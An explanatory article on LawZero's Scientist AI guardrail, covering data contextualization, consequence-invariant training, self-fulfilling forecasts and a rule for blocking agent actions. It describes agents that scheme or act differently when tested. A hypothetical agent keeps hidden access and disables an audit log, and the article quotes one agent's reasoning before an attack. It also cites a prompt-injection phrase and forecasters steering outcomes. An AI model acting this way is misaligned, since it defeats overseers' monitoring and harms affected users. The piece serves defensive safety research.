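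That uncertainty matters less for LawZero's short-term plan. A guardrail that forecasts harm would be useful against reckless agents as well as scheming ones, so most of Bengio's explanation doesn't have to be right. The other plan is to build a new Predictor from scratch, with a training method meant to remove both pressures. The case for doing that depends heavily on whether developers can make ordinary agents reliable.

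## How would it learn from human text without adopting human aims?

LawZero plans to address both the borrowed goals and the repeated falsehoods by rewriting the data before training begins. Fornasiere and colleagues start by observing that even when a sentence is false, it is true that a particular person wrote it at a particular time. For example, Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but it is true that he wrote this.

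### Facts and communication acts

The rewriting, which LawZero calls contextualization, turns every item of data into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said something, along with the source, venue and date, but leaves open whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues make communication acts the default, so almost everything on the internet would become one.

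Their main example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ has the ground rushing upward where physicists would speak of gravity. The dataset would record only that the FAQ made this claim in 2025. Other kinds of text would go in as follows:

| Original text | Record in the dataset | What the Predictor could then weigh |
|---|---|---|
| The output of a program | The output, as a fact | Nothing further |
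| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025 | Whether the Earth is accelerating upward |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Why he said it |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said this | Whether he prefers red |
| "Torture is wrong" | A named person said this | Disputed |

Moral claims are harder to handle because philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "torture is wrong" can be true or false at all. Bengio and colleagues reply that contextualization doesn't have to take sides, because everyone agrees that it is a fact that someone said it. That is enough to store the sentence, but the design also adds the statement "X is true" whenever someone claims X, so somebody still has to decide whether a moral sentence makes a claim. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to statements that are definitely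 true or false, and they don't guarantee that the system would find the moral truth if there is one. According to LawZero, the Predictor could still estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that computer programs are the most important source of facts, since anyone can run a program and see its output. Mathematical proofs checked by software are another source. He would treat scientific data more cautiously, recording only that someone observed a value, perhaps in a separate format, because instruments can be noisy and experimenters can cheat.

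These facts mostly concern subjects far from the ones people worry about, but according to Bengio, the Predictor needs them to learn a language. From theorems and program outputs, it can learn how a statement about the world differs in form from a statement about what someone said. People can then use the factual form to ask about psychology, even though the truth of a particular theorem has no bearing on the answer.

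Contextualization might also help protect against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI system in, say, a web page. The query would present "ignore previous instructions" as text found on a web page, and the Predictor's training would not have taught it to obey such text. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection and leave attacks on the labelling software itself to future work.

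### Why every claim brings a latent variable

A network trained only to predict what people say or write would still be an imitator. It could learn which people say the Earth is flat without estimating the Earth's shape. So whenever the data include someone's claim that X, the design requires the Explainer to include "X is true" among the latent variables that might explain the claim.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a geologist publishes claim X, and would have done so with probability 60% if X were true and 20% if it were false. If p is the Predictor's probability that X is true, the probability of the geologist's publication is:

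0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

Training favours estimates that make the actual records probable, so this record raises p. Other records raise or lower it, and the prior also affects it. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether X is true without ever being given the answer.

A committed flat-Earther would claim the Earth is flat whatever its shape. The two probabilities in the formula are then equal, so p cancels out and the claim doesn't change the Predictor's estimate. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with flat-Earth text. An ordinary language model trained on it would assert that the Earth is flat unless its developers corrected it afterwards. A model trained on contextualized data would instead learn mostly about the people who posted the text.

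Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, objected that today's models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio conceded this but said that models do reproduce biases most people share. Those biases would also be harder for Scientist AI to avoid, because when nearly everyone repeats the same mistake, few records contradict it. The Predictor can detect the error only if it conflicts with other evidence.

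### Five sources, or one source five times

How much repetition should count depends on where the repetitions came from. Take a claim with a prior of 10%, and sources that are each three times likelier to assert it if it is true, like the geologist. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and each independent source multiplies them by 3. With five independent sources:

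odds = (1/9) × 3⁵ = 27, so the probability is 27/28 ≈ 96%

Now suppose that four of the five copied the first. They would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so only the first source counts:

odds = (1/9) × 3 = 1/3, so the probability is 1/4 = 25%

Usually nobody knows for certain who copied whom. Suppose that, before looking at the five reports, we put the chance of copying at 50%. It is tempting to split the difference and answer about 61%, but the right answer is 27%. It would be quite a coincidence for five independent sources all to publish the claim, while one publication followed by four copies is unremarkable. The agreement is itself strong evidence of copying. If copiers always repeat the original and the geologist's 60% and 20% apply to every independent source, the probability of copying rises from 50% to about 97%, and the average is:

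0.97 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 0.96 ≈ 0.27

The Predictor has to learn how sources depend on one another, because a system that only counted assertions would assign a 96% probability to a rumour that began with one blog. This is why each communication act is labelled with its source and date. Five articles that appear within an hour of each other in nearly the same words, for example, probably have one origin.

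### What the Explainer adds

The Explainer is a trained text generator that could produce a statement such as "Four of these reports copied the first." Its output resembles the step-by-step reasoning that chatbots write before they answer, but every step has to be a statement that is either true or false, so that the Predictor can put a probability on it. The Explainer can also arrange its statements in a chain or a network to show which ones depend on which. On the slow route, the system samples several sets of these statements and averages the results.

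A perfect Predictor would give 27% immediately, and by the laws of probability it would reach the same answer through any choice of latent variables. The slow route helps because a real network's immediate answers can be poor, especially on unfamiliar questions, and several small questions may be easier than one large one. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a network's estimate of whether a mathematical conjecture follows from a set of axioms might be very uncertain at first, but much more certain once the network has a sketch of the proof.

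The copying example also shows how a weak Explainer could distort the system's answer. If the Explainer never raised the possibility of copying, and the Predictor's own estimates didn't allow for it, the system would answer 96%. The Predictor can give very little weight to a misleading suggestion, but it can't evaluate a suggestion the Explainer never made.

### What training aims at

A language model that hit its pretraining target exactly would be a perfect imitator. The Predictor's target is instead the posterior, given the contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J, a measure of error, that is zero for the posterior P and positive for every other set of answers Q:

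J(P) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 whenever Q ≠ P

The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run, so the target does too. More computing power should bring the Predictor closer to that target. New data would create a new target for a later run.

An objective like this is easy to find when the answers are known. One standard choice gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln q when a statement turns out true and −ln(1 − q) when it turns out false, where q is the forecast probability that the statement is true. For statements that are true 25% of the time, the average penalty is 0.56 for a forecast of 25% and 2.42 for a forecast of 96%. A forecast of 25% gives the lowest possible average penalty, so the forecaster can't do better by exaggerating.

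The training data doesn't give correct answers for latent variables, so the Predictor has to learn them indirectly, from the records they help to explain and from consistency among its own answers. If it gives 70% to "this server belongs to the supplier" and 50% to the negation, at least one number is wrong, and training can penalise the mismatch without anyone knowing who owns the server. The paper states the property that J must have but gives no formula for a full-scale system.

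Bengio and colleagues argue that changing the prediction target loses none of a language model's knowledge, because contextualization keeps the original words and adds labels. "The next word of this document is 'Paris'" is a statement with a probability, so the Predictor could in principle do everything a next-word predictor does, including predicting what a frightened or scheming person would write. Its model of people would still include human aims, and the design relies on questions phrased as factual not bringing them out. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions and barring questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug.

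### Where the methods came from

The number of possible theories grows quickly, even in small problems. There are 29,281 ways to draw arrows of cause and effect among five variables without creating a loop, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways among ten. In 2021, researchers at Mila, including Bengio, introduced generative flow networks, a way to sample from such huge sets.

A generative flow network builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each possible object in proportion to a score. If three theories have scores of 6, 3 and 1, the trained network would produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a system that had learned to maximise its score would always produce the first. If a theory's score is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives the data, the network samples from the posterior and still produces the less likely theories some of the time. Tristan Deleu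 and colleagues applied this method to causal diagrams in *Bayesian structure learning with generative flow networks* (2022), building each diagram one arrow at a time.

Edward Hu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2024). Amortized inference means training a network once to give approximate answers directly, so that all later questions share the computation spent on training. Hu's team trained a language model to sample unobserved text, such as the reasoning that connects a question to its answer, in proportion to its posterior probability. The Explainer is meant to do much the same with latent statements.

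The July 2026 paper describes training as removing inconsistencies among probabilities, and cites earlier work on this by its second author, Oliver Richardson. It mentions generative flow networks only in a footnote, as an early implementation, and doesn't commit LawZero to them. Any method could be used if its objective had the right minimum. A causal diagram has a fixed list of variables, but the Predictor is supposed to handle almost any statement someone could write in English, so the early successes are weak evidence about whether the full system would work.

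### Would "true" still mean true?

The scheme depends on how the Predictor learns to treat the words "X is true". Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will usually play a central part in the best explanations of what people say. They reason that beliefs have causes. If a chemical is toxic, that fact helps to explain a laboratory report, a warning label and a worker's complaint, while a theory made up only of utterances has to account for each of them separately. Facts also constrain one another. A chemical can't be both toxic and harmless at the same dose, even though there can be accurate records of one person saying it is toxic and another saying it is harmless.

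The argument is plausible, but a similar explanation is hard to rule out. "Most experts accept X" is also a single statement, and it explains textbooks, news stories and exam answers very simply. If the Predictor came to treat "X is true" as meaning roughly "most experts accept X", its answers would be good wherever the experts were right, and the difference would be hard to notice.

According to the paper, a wrong meaning for a word would fit the data less well, because the same word appears in measurements, translations, deductions and contradictions, and the meaning would have to fit all of them. This seems a fairly strong safeguard in chemistry, where measurements can show that the experts are wrong. It is weaker for a person's intentions, which nobody can observe directly.

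The approach also assumes that the factual form will keep its meaning in subjects where the Predictor has encountered only claims. Wiblin said he could imagine the approach carrying over well from mathematics to psychology, or failing completely. Bengio expects any failure to show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1, which he would prefer to the overconfidence of current models. That would be a fairly safe way to fail. But a Predictor that had learned, without anyone noticing, to report expert opinion would give confident answers about what experts believe when asked what is true.

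Bengio and colleagues say these assumptions need testing, and they propose some tests. Researchers could ask about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could also paraphrase or translate a question and check that the answer stays the same, or check that the probabilities given to contradictory statements are consistent.

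A Predictor that only reported expert opinion might pass most of those tests, so cases where the experts were wrong would be more revealing. Before the 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and they took years to accept the discovery that a bacterium causes most of them. A Predictor trained on data from partway through those years should assign a higher probability to the claim that a bacterium causes most ulcers than to the claim that most doctors accept this.

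### Labelling the internet

Nobody could contextualize trillions of words by hand, so LawZero still needs an algorithm to do it. In the interview, Wiblin suggested using existing language models, with some human oversight, to label who said what and pick out a conservative set of facts. Bengio said this was exactly the plan. The plan is practical, but it makes the Predictor's data depend on the kind of model that LawZero distrusts. Much ordinary text would also be hard to label. For example, a newspaper may quote a minister who is summarising a leaked report, and an unsigned forum post may be a joke.

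LawZero's examples show how hard it is to separate facts from claims. Its explanation of the design lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but it also says scientific theories people communicate should count as communication acts, so that the Predictor can question the current consensus. Under that stricter rule, the dataset would contain only the studies' measurements and the researchers' claims about smoking and cancer, and the Predictor would have to infer from them whether smoking increases the risk.

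The stricter rule looks safer because mistakes among the facts are hard to undo. Bayes' rule treats the data as certain, so if the software files a false statement as a fact, the statement's posterior probability stays at 100% however much evidence contradicts it. Filing the statement as somebody's claim lets that probability fall almost to zero.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference. That is probably right for scattered mistakes, but a consistent mistake, such as labeling one government's economic statistics as direct measurements, would be more serious. The paper recommends checks on data quality and more cautious answers where the labels are in doubt. It also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the result.

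### How close could it get to the posterior?

No real network will match the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a more modest goal called epistemic caution: the Predictor should very rarely give confident answers that the posterior doesn't support. With the definition's adjustable margin set at 10%, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The Predictor is cautious if these failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

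The paper proves that the Predictor will be cautious in this sense if its answers converge to the posterior on almost all the questions it receives. The proof is short. Every failure requires an answer more than 5 percentage points from the posterior, so failures must be rare once nearly all answers are closer than that. Nearly all the difficulty is in achieving the convergence that the proof assumes, which is also what makes large Bayesian problems hard.

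The paper addresses this difficulty by limiting its accuracy claims to what happens with enough data and computing power, as is common in learning theory. Until then, the Explainer is meant to reduce the error, and the scaffold is meant to leave a margin for what remains. For example, if the Predictor were reliably within 2 percentage points of the posterior and people would accept a risk of 5%, the scaffold could approve only actions with a predicted risk below 3%. Setting this margin requires measuring the error, which the paper leaves to future work. Even a well-trained Predictor could be badly overconfident on rare questions.

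Accuracy here also means closeness to the posterior, which can be wrong. The paper assumes that the prior allows a correct theory of the world, a fairly safe assumption because a theory can be a computer program of any length. It also assumes that the data become informative enough to identify such a theory. A finite dataset may not contain enough evidence to recognise a new kind of danger, in which case even a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would miss it.

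### Starting from an untrained network

The paper's design does not start from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned from text that mixes facts with claims, so how it represents "X is true" may be hard to separate from how it represents "people write X".

Bengio expects training from scratch to cost about as much as it does for an ordinary model of the same size, because the network and most of the methods would be the same. This may be optimistic, because the Explainer also has to propose latent statements during training and the Predictor has to score them, which next-word prediction doesn't require. Even on his estimate, a full-scale Predictor would cost billions of dollars, far more than the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised.

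To gather evidence more cheaply, LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with open models of the same size trained on the same text. It would also continue training larger pretrained models with contextualized data and the new objective. Bengio accepts that the second approach loses the mathematical guarantees, but he hopes to show that honesty improves steadily as training continues, without a loss of capability.

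Only the small models can show whether contextualization stops human aims from forming, because the larger ones will already have learned from ordinary text. LawZero says Anthropic has found that models are more likely to misbehave after training on text that mentions the misbehaviour. LawZero could add such text, labelled, to a small Predictor's training data and see whether its factual answers became less honest. If the answers stayed as honest, the result would be good evidence for contextualization, although a model that small might not be capable of the strategic deception that worries Bengio most.

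## How can a system predict consequences without caring about them?

Contextualization deals only with the goals a network might copy from human writers. Bengio also worries that rewarding a system for results teaches it to pursue them. A guardrail has to forecast the results of actions, and its forecasts may change what people do.

LawZero's solution is a training rule called consequence invariance, which forbids favouring a Predictor for the effects its answers would have on the world. The Predictor may learn that publishing a certain forecast would start a panic, but training must not make it more or less likely to give that forecast because of the panic. LawZero calls such a system disinterested, meaning it has no stake in the outcomes of its predictions.

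LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who wants to predict how the team will do at the World Cup. He could predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the forecast come true. Training that rewarded forecasts only for coming true would reward him for this. If he were tested on matches that had already finished, throwing a game could not improve his score.

### What the rule forbids and allows

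| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Rewarding the Predictor because its answer led to a good outcome | Asking the Predictor what an answer would lead to |
| Choosing among saved versions by their errors after release | Choosing among saved versions by their errors on the fixed dataset |
| Training on live forecasts while people are acting on them | Adding later observations to a new dataset for a new training run |
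| Rewarding an answer for effects the Predictor merely expects | Letting the guardrail block an answer because of its expected effects |

Developers routinely save copies of a network during training and keep the best one. If they released ten copies and kept the one that made the fewest errors, they might pick a copy whose answers had made the world easier to predict. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio warned that a system trained to reduce its errors after release would have an incentive to bias its forecasts so that engineers gave it more computing power.

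Cutting the system off from the world during training only partly solves this, because a Predictor with a good model of the world could still work out how a biased answer would reduce its later errors. Bengio therefore rules out training on anticipated interactions as well as real ones. Fornasiere and colleagues call the permitted training signal myopic because it covers only the accuracy of the current answer, given the data at hand.

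### Treating a released forecast as an intervention

The Predictor still has to answer questions about its own influence. LawZero handles these with a distinction borrowed from the study of cause and effect. Suppose a respected forecaster puts the chance of a run on a bank at 90%. A reader would reasonably infer that the bank was already in trouble. But if a prankster had typed in the 90%, the number would not be evidence about the bank's accounts, though it could still frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

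The prankster's number is an intervention, a value set from outside. The design treats every released prediction as an intervention, written do(release q), where q is the number released. Adding do(release q) to a question may change the Predictor's beliefs about the future, but never its beliefs about the past. Fornasiere and colleagues phrase the question as "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q". During training, the Predictor is given this question with different values of q, and no signal may pass back from the imagined results to the Predictor's choice of answer.

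They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. This is partly because only one number is ever released, so nobody observes what the others would have caused. The first Predictor will also have no record of how people respond to it. Under the design's assumption that causal mechanisms stay the same over time, the Predictor could extrapolate from how people have reacted to economists or weather forecasters. That may work badly if people come to trust the Predictor much more than they trust economists.

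Training also needs to keep forecasts of consequences from changing the Predictor's beliefs about how the world works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Predictor gives a 30% probability to "this drug damages the liver". A patient's chance of falling ill is 50% if the drug does and 2% if it doesn't. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a forecast of about 16%. If the Predictor currently forecasts 5%, its answers are inconsistent, and training could fix this by raising the forecast to 16% or by lowering the belief about the drug to about 6%. The second fix is wrong because the belief about the drug should rest on evidence, not on the forecast.

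The July 2026 safety paper suggests splitting the training objective to prevent this:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

D is the fixed dataset. Q_past covers the Predictor's answers about the data and its causes, and Q_future its answers about what will happen. The letters sg stand for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust the network. In the drug example, the 30% would stay fixed while the second term pulled the forecast up to 16%. Bengio's team has not yet analysed whether this split satisfies the formal version of the rule.

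### The formal definition

The formal version uses symmetry and is meant to detect preferences by their effects, whatever the training code looks like. Each way the world could turn out has a prior probability, and a relabelling swaps these possible worlds around. The definition considers only relabellings that leave the past unchanged, including the whole training dataset, and that preserve the prior probability of every event. For example, a relabelling could swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, as long as it also swaps everything that depends on the toss.

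Call the relabelling σ, and let σQ be the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled one. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ:

J(σQ) = J(Q)

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

ν is the probability that one training step turns the Predictor on the right of the bar into the one on the left. So swapping heads and tails must leave the Predictor's score unchanged, and each training step must be as likely as the same step with heads and tails swapped.

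This rule catches objectives that reward outcomes. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate. Releasing the first would make one event more likely, and releasing the second would do the same for another event with the same prior probability. Suppose also that the objective gives the first Predictor a better score only because it rewards the first event over the second. If the two events swap labels, the second Predictor gets the better score, so the objective breaks the rule that relabelling must not change the score. Bengio's team offers this as an argument and leaves the exact relation between the plain rule and the formal one to future work.

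They do prove that the posterior, the target of training, has the corresponding symmetry. A posterior probability is the prior probability of the statement, context and data together, divided by the prior probability of the context and data alone. Relabelling leaves the data unchanged and preserves both prior probabilities, so the posterior stays the same. The symmetry doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a Predictor that answered 50% to everything would have it too.

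The rule applies to the training process, and a Predictor partway through training will usually lack the symmetry because its errors are lopsided. The paper's main theorem addresses whether such errors could add up to something dangerous. The definition is also only as neutral as the prior, and engineers would find it hard to tell from a system's answers whether the definition is met.

### A random walk that follows the forecast

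The paper's main example shows what the symmetry rules out. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Its chance of moving right equals the probability the Predictor announced for that move, kept between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct.

This lets a Predictor steer the marker without being wrong. Suppose it forecasts 75% whenever the marker is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above. The marker would drift right by half a step per turn on average, reach +10 after about 20 turns and then hover around it. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated throughout, so no test of accuracy would detect the steering.

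Now swap left and right in all the future coin flips and released forecasts. This relabelling preserves the prior if every possible released forecast was equally likely beforehand, which the example assumes. A Predictor with the required symmetry must then satisfy:

Q(right | z) + Q(right | −z) = 100%

where z is the marker's position. The table applies this test to three ways of steering, using +10 as an illustrative target.

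| Position | Steer to +10 | Steer to 0 | Steer to the nearer of −10 and +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −5 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 15 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Passes the test? | No | Yes | Yes |

Steering to +10 fails because the forecasts at −5 and 5 add up to 150%, and because the forecast at 0 has to be 50%. Steering to 0 passes because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio's team acknowledges that there is no protection against steering to a target at the point of symmetry.

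The last column passes because the pull toward +10 on one side matches the pull toward −10 on the other. If the line stood for public opinion, a Predictor with this symmetry could not favour the left or the right, but it could still push opinion toward the centre or toward both extremes.

More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, the positions form a circle and the marker starts at a random one. Every rotation of the circle is then a valid relabelling, so the Predictor must give the same forecast at every position and cannot drive the marker to any particular one. The second limit the paper states is that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's questions can express them. The paper does not analyse how many exist in realistic cases.

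"The marker reaches +10" has an obvious mirror image, but one for "the operators switch off the monitoring" is much harder to find, because an equally probable counterpart would have to fit with everything else in the world. Bengio's team points out that relabelling the random events of the future always supplies some symmetries, but many of these may have no description in ordinary language. For real harms, then, the plain ban on rewarding consequences probably matters more than the formal definition.

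### Forecasts that make themselves true

In the random walk, many different forecasts would each have come true. Markets can behave in a similar way. Suppose a widely read system forecasts whether a share price will fall this week, and gloomy forecasts lead some investors to sell. With invented numbers, let the chance of a fall be 20% plus half the published forecast. Publishing 20% would raise the chance to 30%, so the forecast would be wrong as soon as it appeared. Only one number is still right after publication:

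q = 0.2 + 0.5q, so q = 0.4

A forecast like this is called a fixed point. The general condition in LawZero's design is:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

In words, the system should release a number that the Predictor would still give after taking the effects of the release into account.

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy after publication would announce a 0% chance of a fall, not 40%. Its average squared error in this market is 0.2 + 0.1q, which is lowest when q is zero. It would be wrong one week in five, but it would still score best because a calm market is easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem is general. Even with scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence, a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% almost never matches what the forecaster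 believes once forecasts affect the outcome, under fairly mild conditions. For yes-or-no questions, people who know a limit on the forecaster's influence can design a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as they like. No scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

They also give an example with several fixed points. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the actual probability becomes:

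f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of those forecasts would be correct once published. But according to this formula, a system rewarded for low squared error would do best to publish a false one, announcing a run as certain and thereby making one about 95% likely. Its expected error would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10% or 90%.

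In LawZero's July design, the scaffold chooses among the fixed points using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, it would publish the 10% forecast. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested that the choice could instead ignore consequences, for example by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". That would presumably be 60%, the closest to even odds, and the bank would then suffer a run six times out of ten. The July design looks better for depositors, but it means the people who write the criteria are deliberately steering events.

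Sometimes no fixed point exists. If drivers avoided a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam was above 50%, and crowded onto it otherwise, any forecast might become wrong once drivers reacted to it. The scaffold could then release the number that came closest to satisfying the condition.

These cases show that LawZero's plain-language definition of "care" is too broad. It says a system cares about consequences if they influence its outputs in any way, so a system that publishes 40% because of how investors will react would count as caring. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that training gives the Predictor no reason to prefer one outcome to another, and that any preference in the scaffold is written where people can read it.

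### Does retraining bring the feedback back?

The rule allows developers to record what happened after a release and train a new Predictor on the larger dataset, which will include some effects of the old Predictor's answers.

Oesterheld and colleagues analysed a simple version of this loop, in which each new forecast is fitted to the results of the last one. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts approach a fixed point, but which one they reach depends on the first forecast, not on any goal. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% produces runs 47.6% of the time, so the next forecast is 47.6%, and later ones fall toward 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the next is 71.8%, and later ones climb toward 90%. Retraining therefore does not in itself reward the forecaster for causing runs, but an honest forecaster that started with too high a forecast could still make them common.

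The formal rule seems unable to prevent this, because a run that has already happened is in the past by the next round of training, and the relabellings never change the past. A better protection is to record every released forecast as an intervention. The new Predictor could then learn that gloomy forecasts had helped to cause the runs, and the scaffold would have a chance to publish 10%.

An experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why it is important to keep those causes separate. In a simple game, cooperating lost a learner half a point on the current turn and gained it a full point on the next. The training method, Q-learning, gave credit only for the current turn, so the learner should have stopped cooperating. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its previous move was usually the same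 as its current one, so cooperating appeared to raise its score immediately, and the learner picked up a strategy with long-term benefits without being rewarded for them.

### Choosing between designs

Selecting among several systems can bring back the forbidden feedback more directly. In another of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner had to predict two random numbers, both averaging zero. If its prediction for one of them was above 0.5, the other became easier to predict on the next step. With ordinary training, the learner correctly predicted zero for both and did not use this effect to make its next prediction easier.

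The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to sacrifice accuracy on the current step to make later steps easier. Selecting learners by their results was enough to change their behaviour, even though the measure of success was still prediction error and the inner training method was still short-sighted.

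LawZero's rule forbids this kind of selection inside a training run, but it is less clear how the rule applies to the people who decide which design to build next. Suppose LawZero released two guardrails and found that customers had fewer incidents with one of them. Engineers would naturally want to reuse that design, and ignoring the evidence might even be irresponsible. But they would be choosing a Predictor by its consequences, just as the outer loop did.

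Human choices of this kind are slow, which limits the danger. Picking the best of eight designs once a year supplies only three bits of information annually, probably far too little to build an elaborate hidden strategy from nothing. But selection could easily favour a simple bias. For example, if customers dislike having useful work blocked, repeated selection could favour guardrails that underestimate risk.

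Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that any changes it made benefited another learner. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in a simulation of news recommendation, where selection among recommenders had increased their accuracy but also shifted readers' interests faster.

A more cautious approach would be to compare designs on the fixed dataset, or on forecasts kept sealed until the events are over. A sealed forecast cannot influence what it predicts, so choosing the most accurate design would not reward steering. But sealed tests cannot measure how well a guardrail performs once agents and their operators adapt to its decisions, which is what a company would most want to know before buying one.

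## How would it decide whether to block an agent's action?

The guardrail would block an action if the Predictor estimated that taking it would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set limit. People would choose the harm and the limit.

The guardrail checks each action as the agent proposes it, because tests before release cover only a sample of the situations an agent will meet. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests can reveal problems, but passing them proves little. Real conditions may differ from the test, and the agent may behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

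### From proposal to decision

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor could estimate how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness.

Suppose the agent maintains a hospital's computers. The patch fixes a flaw that lets outsiders crash the appointment system, but it also creates a remote-login account on the server that holds patient records. The agent says in a note that it needs the account to check the repair.

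The scaffold holds the patch back and builds a query, as in the example of the script, but adds a log of what the agent has already done. Iulian Serban, LawZero's senior director of research and development, says the system would analyse an agent's actions, responses and history. The history matters because a harmless-looking action can be the last step of a harmful series. The scaffold enters the agent's note as a communication act, so the Predictor treats it as a reason the agent gave, which may not be the real one.

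The Predictor might assess the statement "patient records will leave the hospital's control within a month". It estimates the probability twice, once assuming that the scaffold releases the patch and once assuming that it doesn't. Both are interventions, like the released forecasts in the bank example, so withholding the patch doesn't count as evidence that something was wrong with it.

Lu and Bengio write that, besides refusing an action, the software around the agent can add controls, ask for a revised plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. Here the obvious revision is to install the patch without the login account.

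### Where motives come in

The danger of the new account depends partly on why the agent created it. The Explainer might propose the latent statement "the agent created this account to keep its access after the task ends". Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is true of 0.1% of agents in this position. The records leak half the time if it is true and 0.1% of the time if it is false:

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.15%

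Now the log shows that the agent switched off an audit record that morning, which 40% of agents with this aim would do and 1% of the others. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the aim from 0.1% to about 4%, and the estimated harm rises with it:

0.0385 × 0.5 + 0.9615 × 0.001 ≈ 2%

A suspected motive affects the guardrail's decision only by changing its estimate of harm, so the guardrail doesn't need to determine whether the agent actually has that motive. Even a 4% probability that the agent has it can account for most of the estimated harm.

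Nobody can observe an agent's motives, so they have to be inferred. A server log records a command but not its purpose. An agent's written reasoning helps, though training shapes what it writes. Lu and Bengio quote one agent's reasoning from the lead-up to the Hugging Face attack: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." An agent whose training had penalised such remarks might have attacked without writing them down.

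Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor can still be right about an agent's motives in a limited sense. The prior and the data together determine the posterior probability that the agent has a certain aim, so the claim "that probability is below 5%" is either true or false, even if nobody can ever check the aim itself. But if a careful deceiver leaves no traces, the posterior stays close to the prior, and the guardrail has to rely on what the action would make possible.

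### The rule for a single action

The rule compares the two harm estimates on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

added risk = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld)

The scaffold blocks the action if the added risk reaches a threshold. The July 2026 paper states the rule for releasing the Predictor's own answers, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail would ask the same question about an agent's actions. For the hospital patch, with a 2% chance of harm if released and 0.1% if withheld:

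ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −3.9 + 6.9 = 3.0

A threshold of 0.69 corresponds to a doubling of the odds, since ln 2 is about 0.69. The table shows how this threshold applies to the patch and some other cases.

| Harm if released | Harm if withheld | Added risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 3.0 | Block |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.41 | Release |
| 0.11% | 0.1% | 0.095 | Release |
| 0.003% | 0.001% | 1.1 | Block |
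| 50% | 40% | 0.41 | Release |

The second row is the patch before the scaffold found the gap in the audit record, so the agent's history changes the decision.

In the last two rows, the rule blocks an action that adds 2 chances in 100,000 of harm but releases one that adds 10 in 100. This scale makes sense for catastrophes, which should start out so unlikely that even a tripling is alarming, but it works badly when the situation is already dangerous. The paper's rule measures only what a release adds, so it would need a separate cap on total predicted harm to catch the last case.

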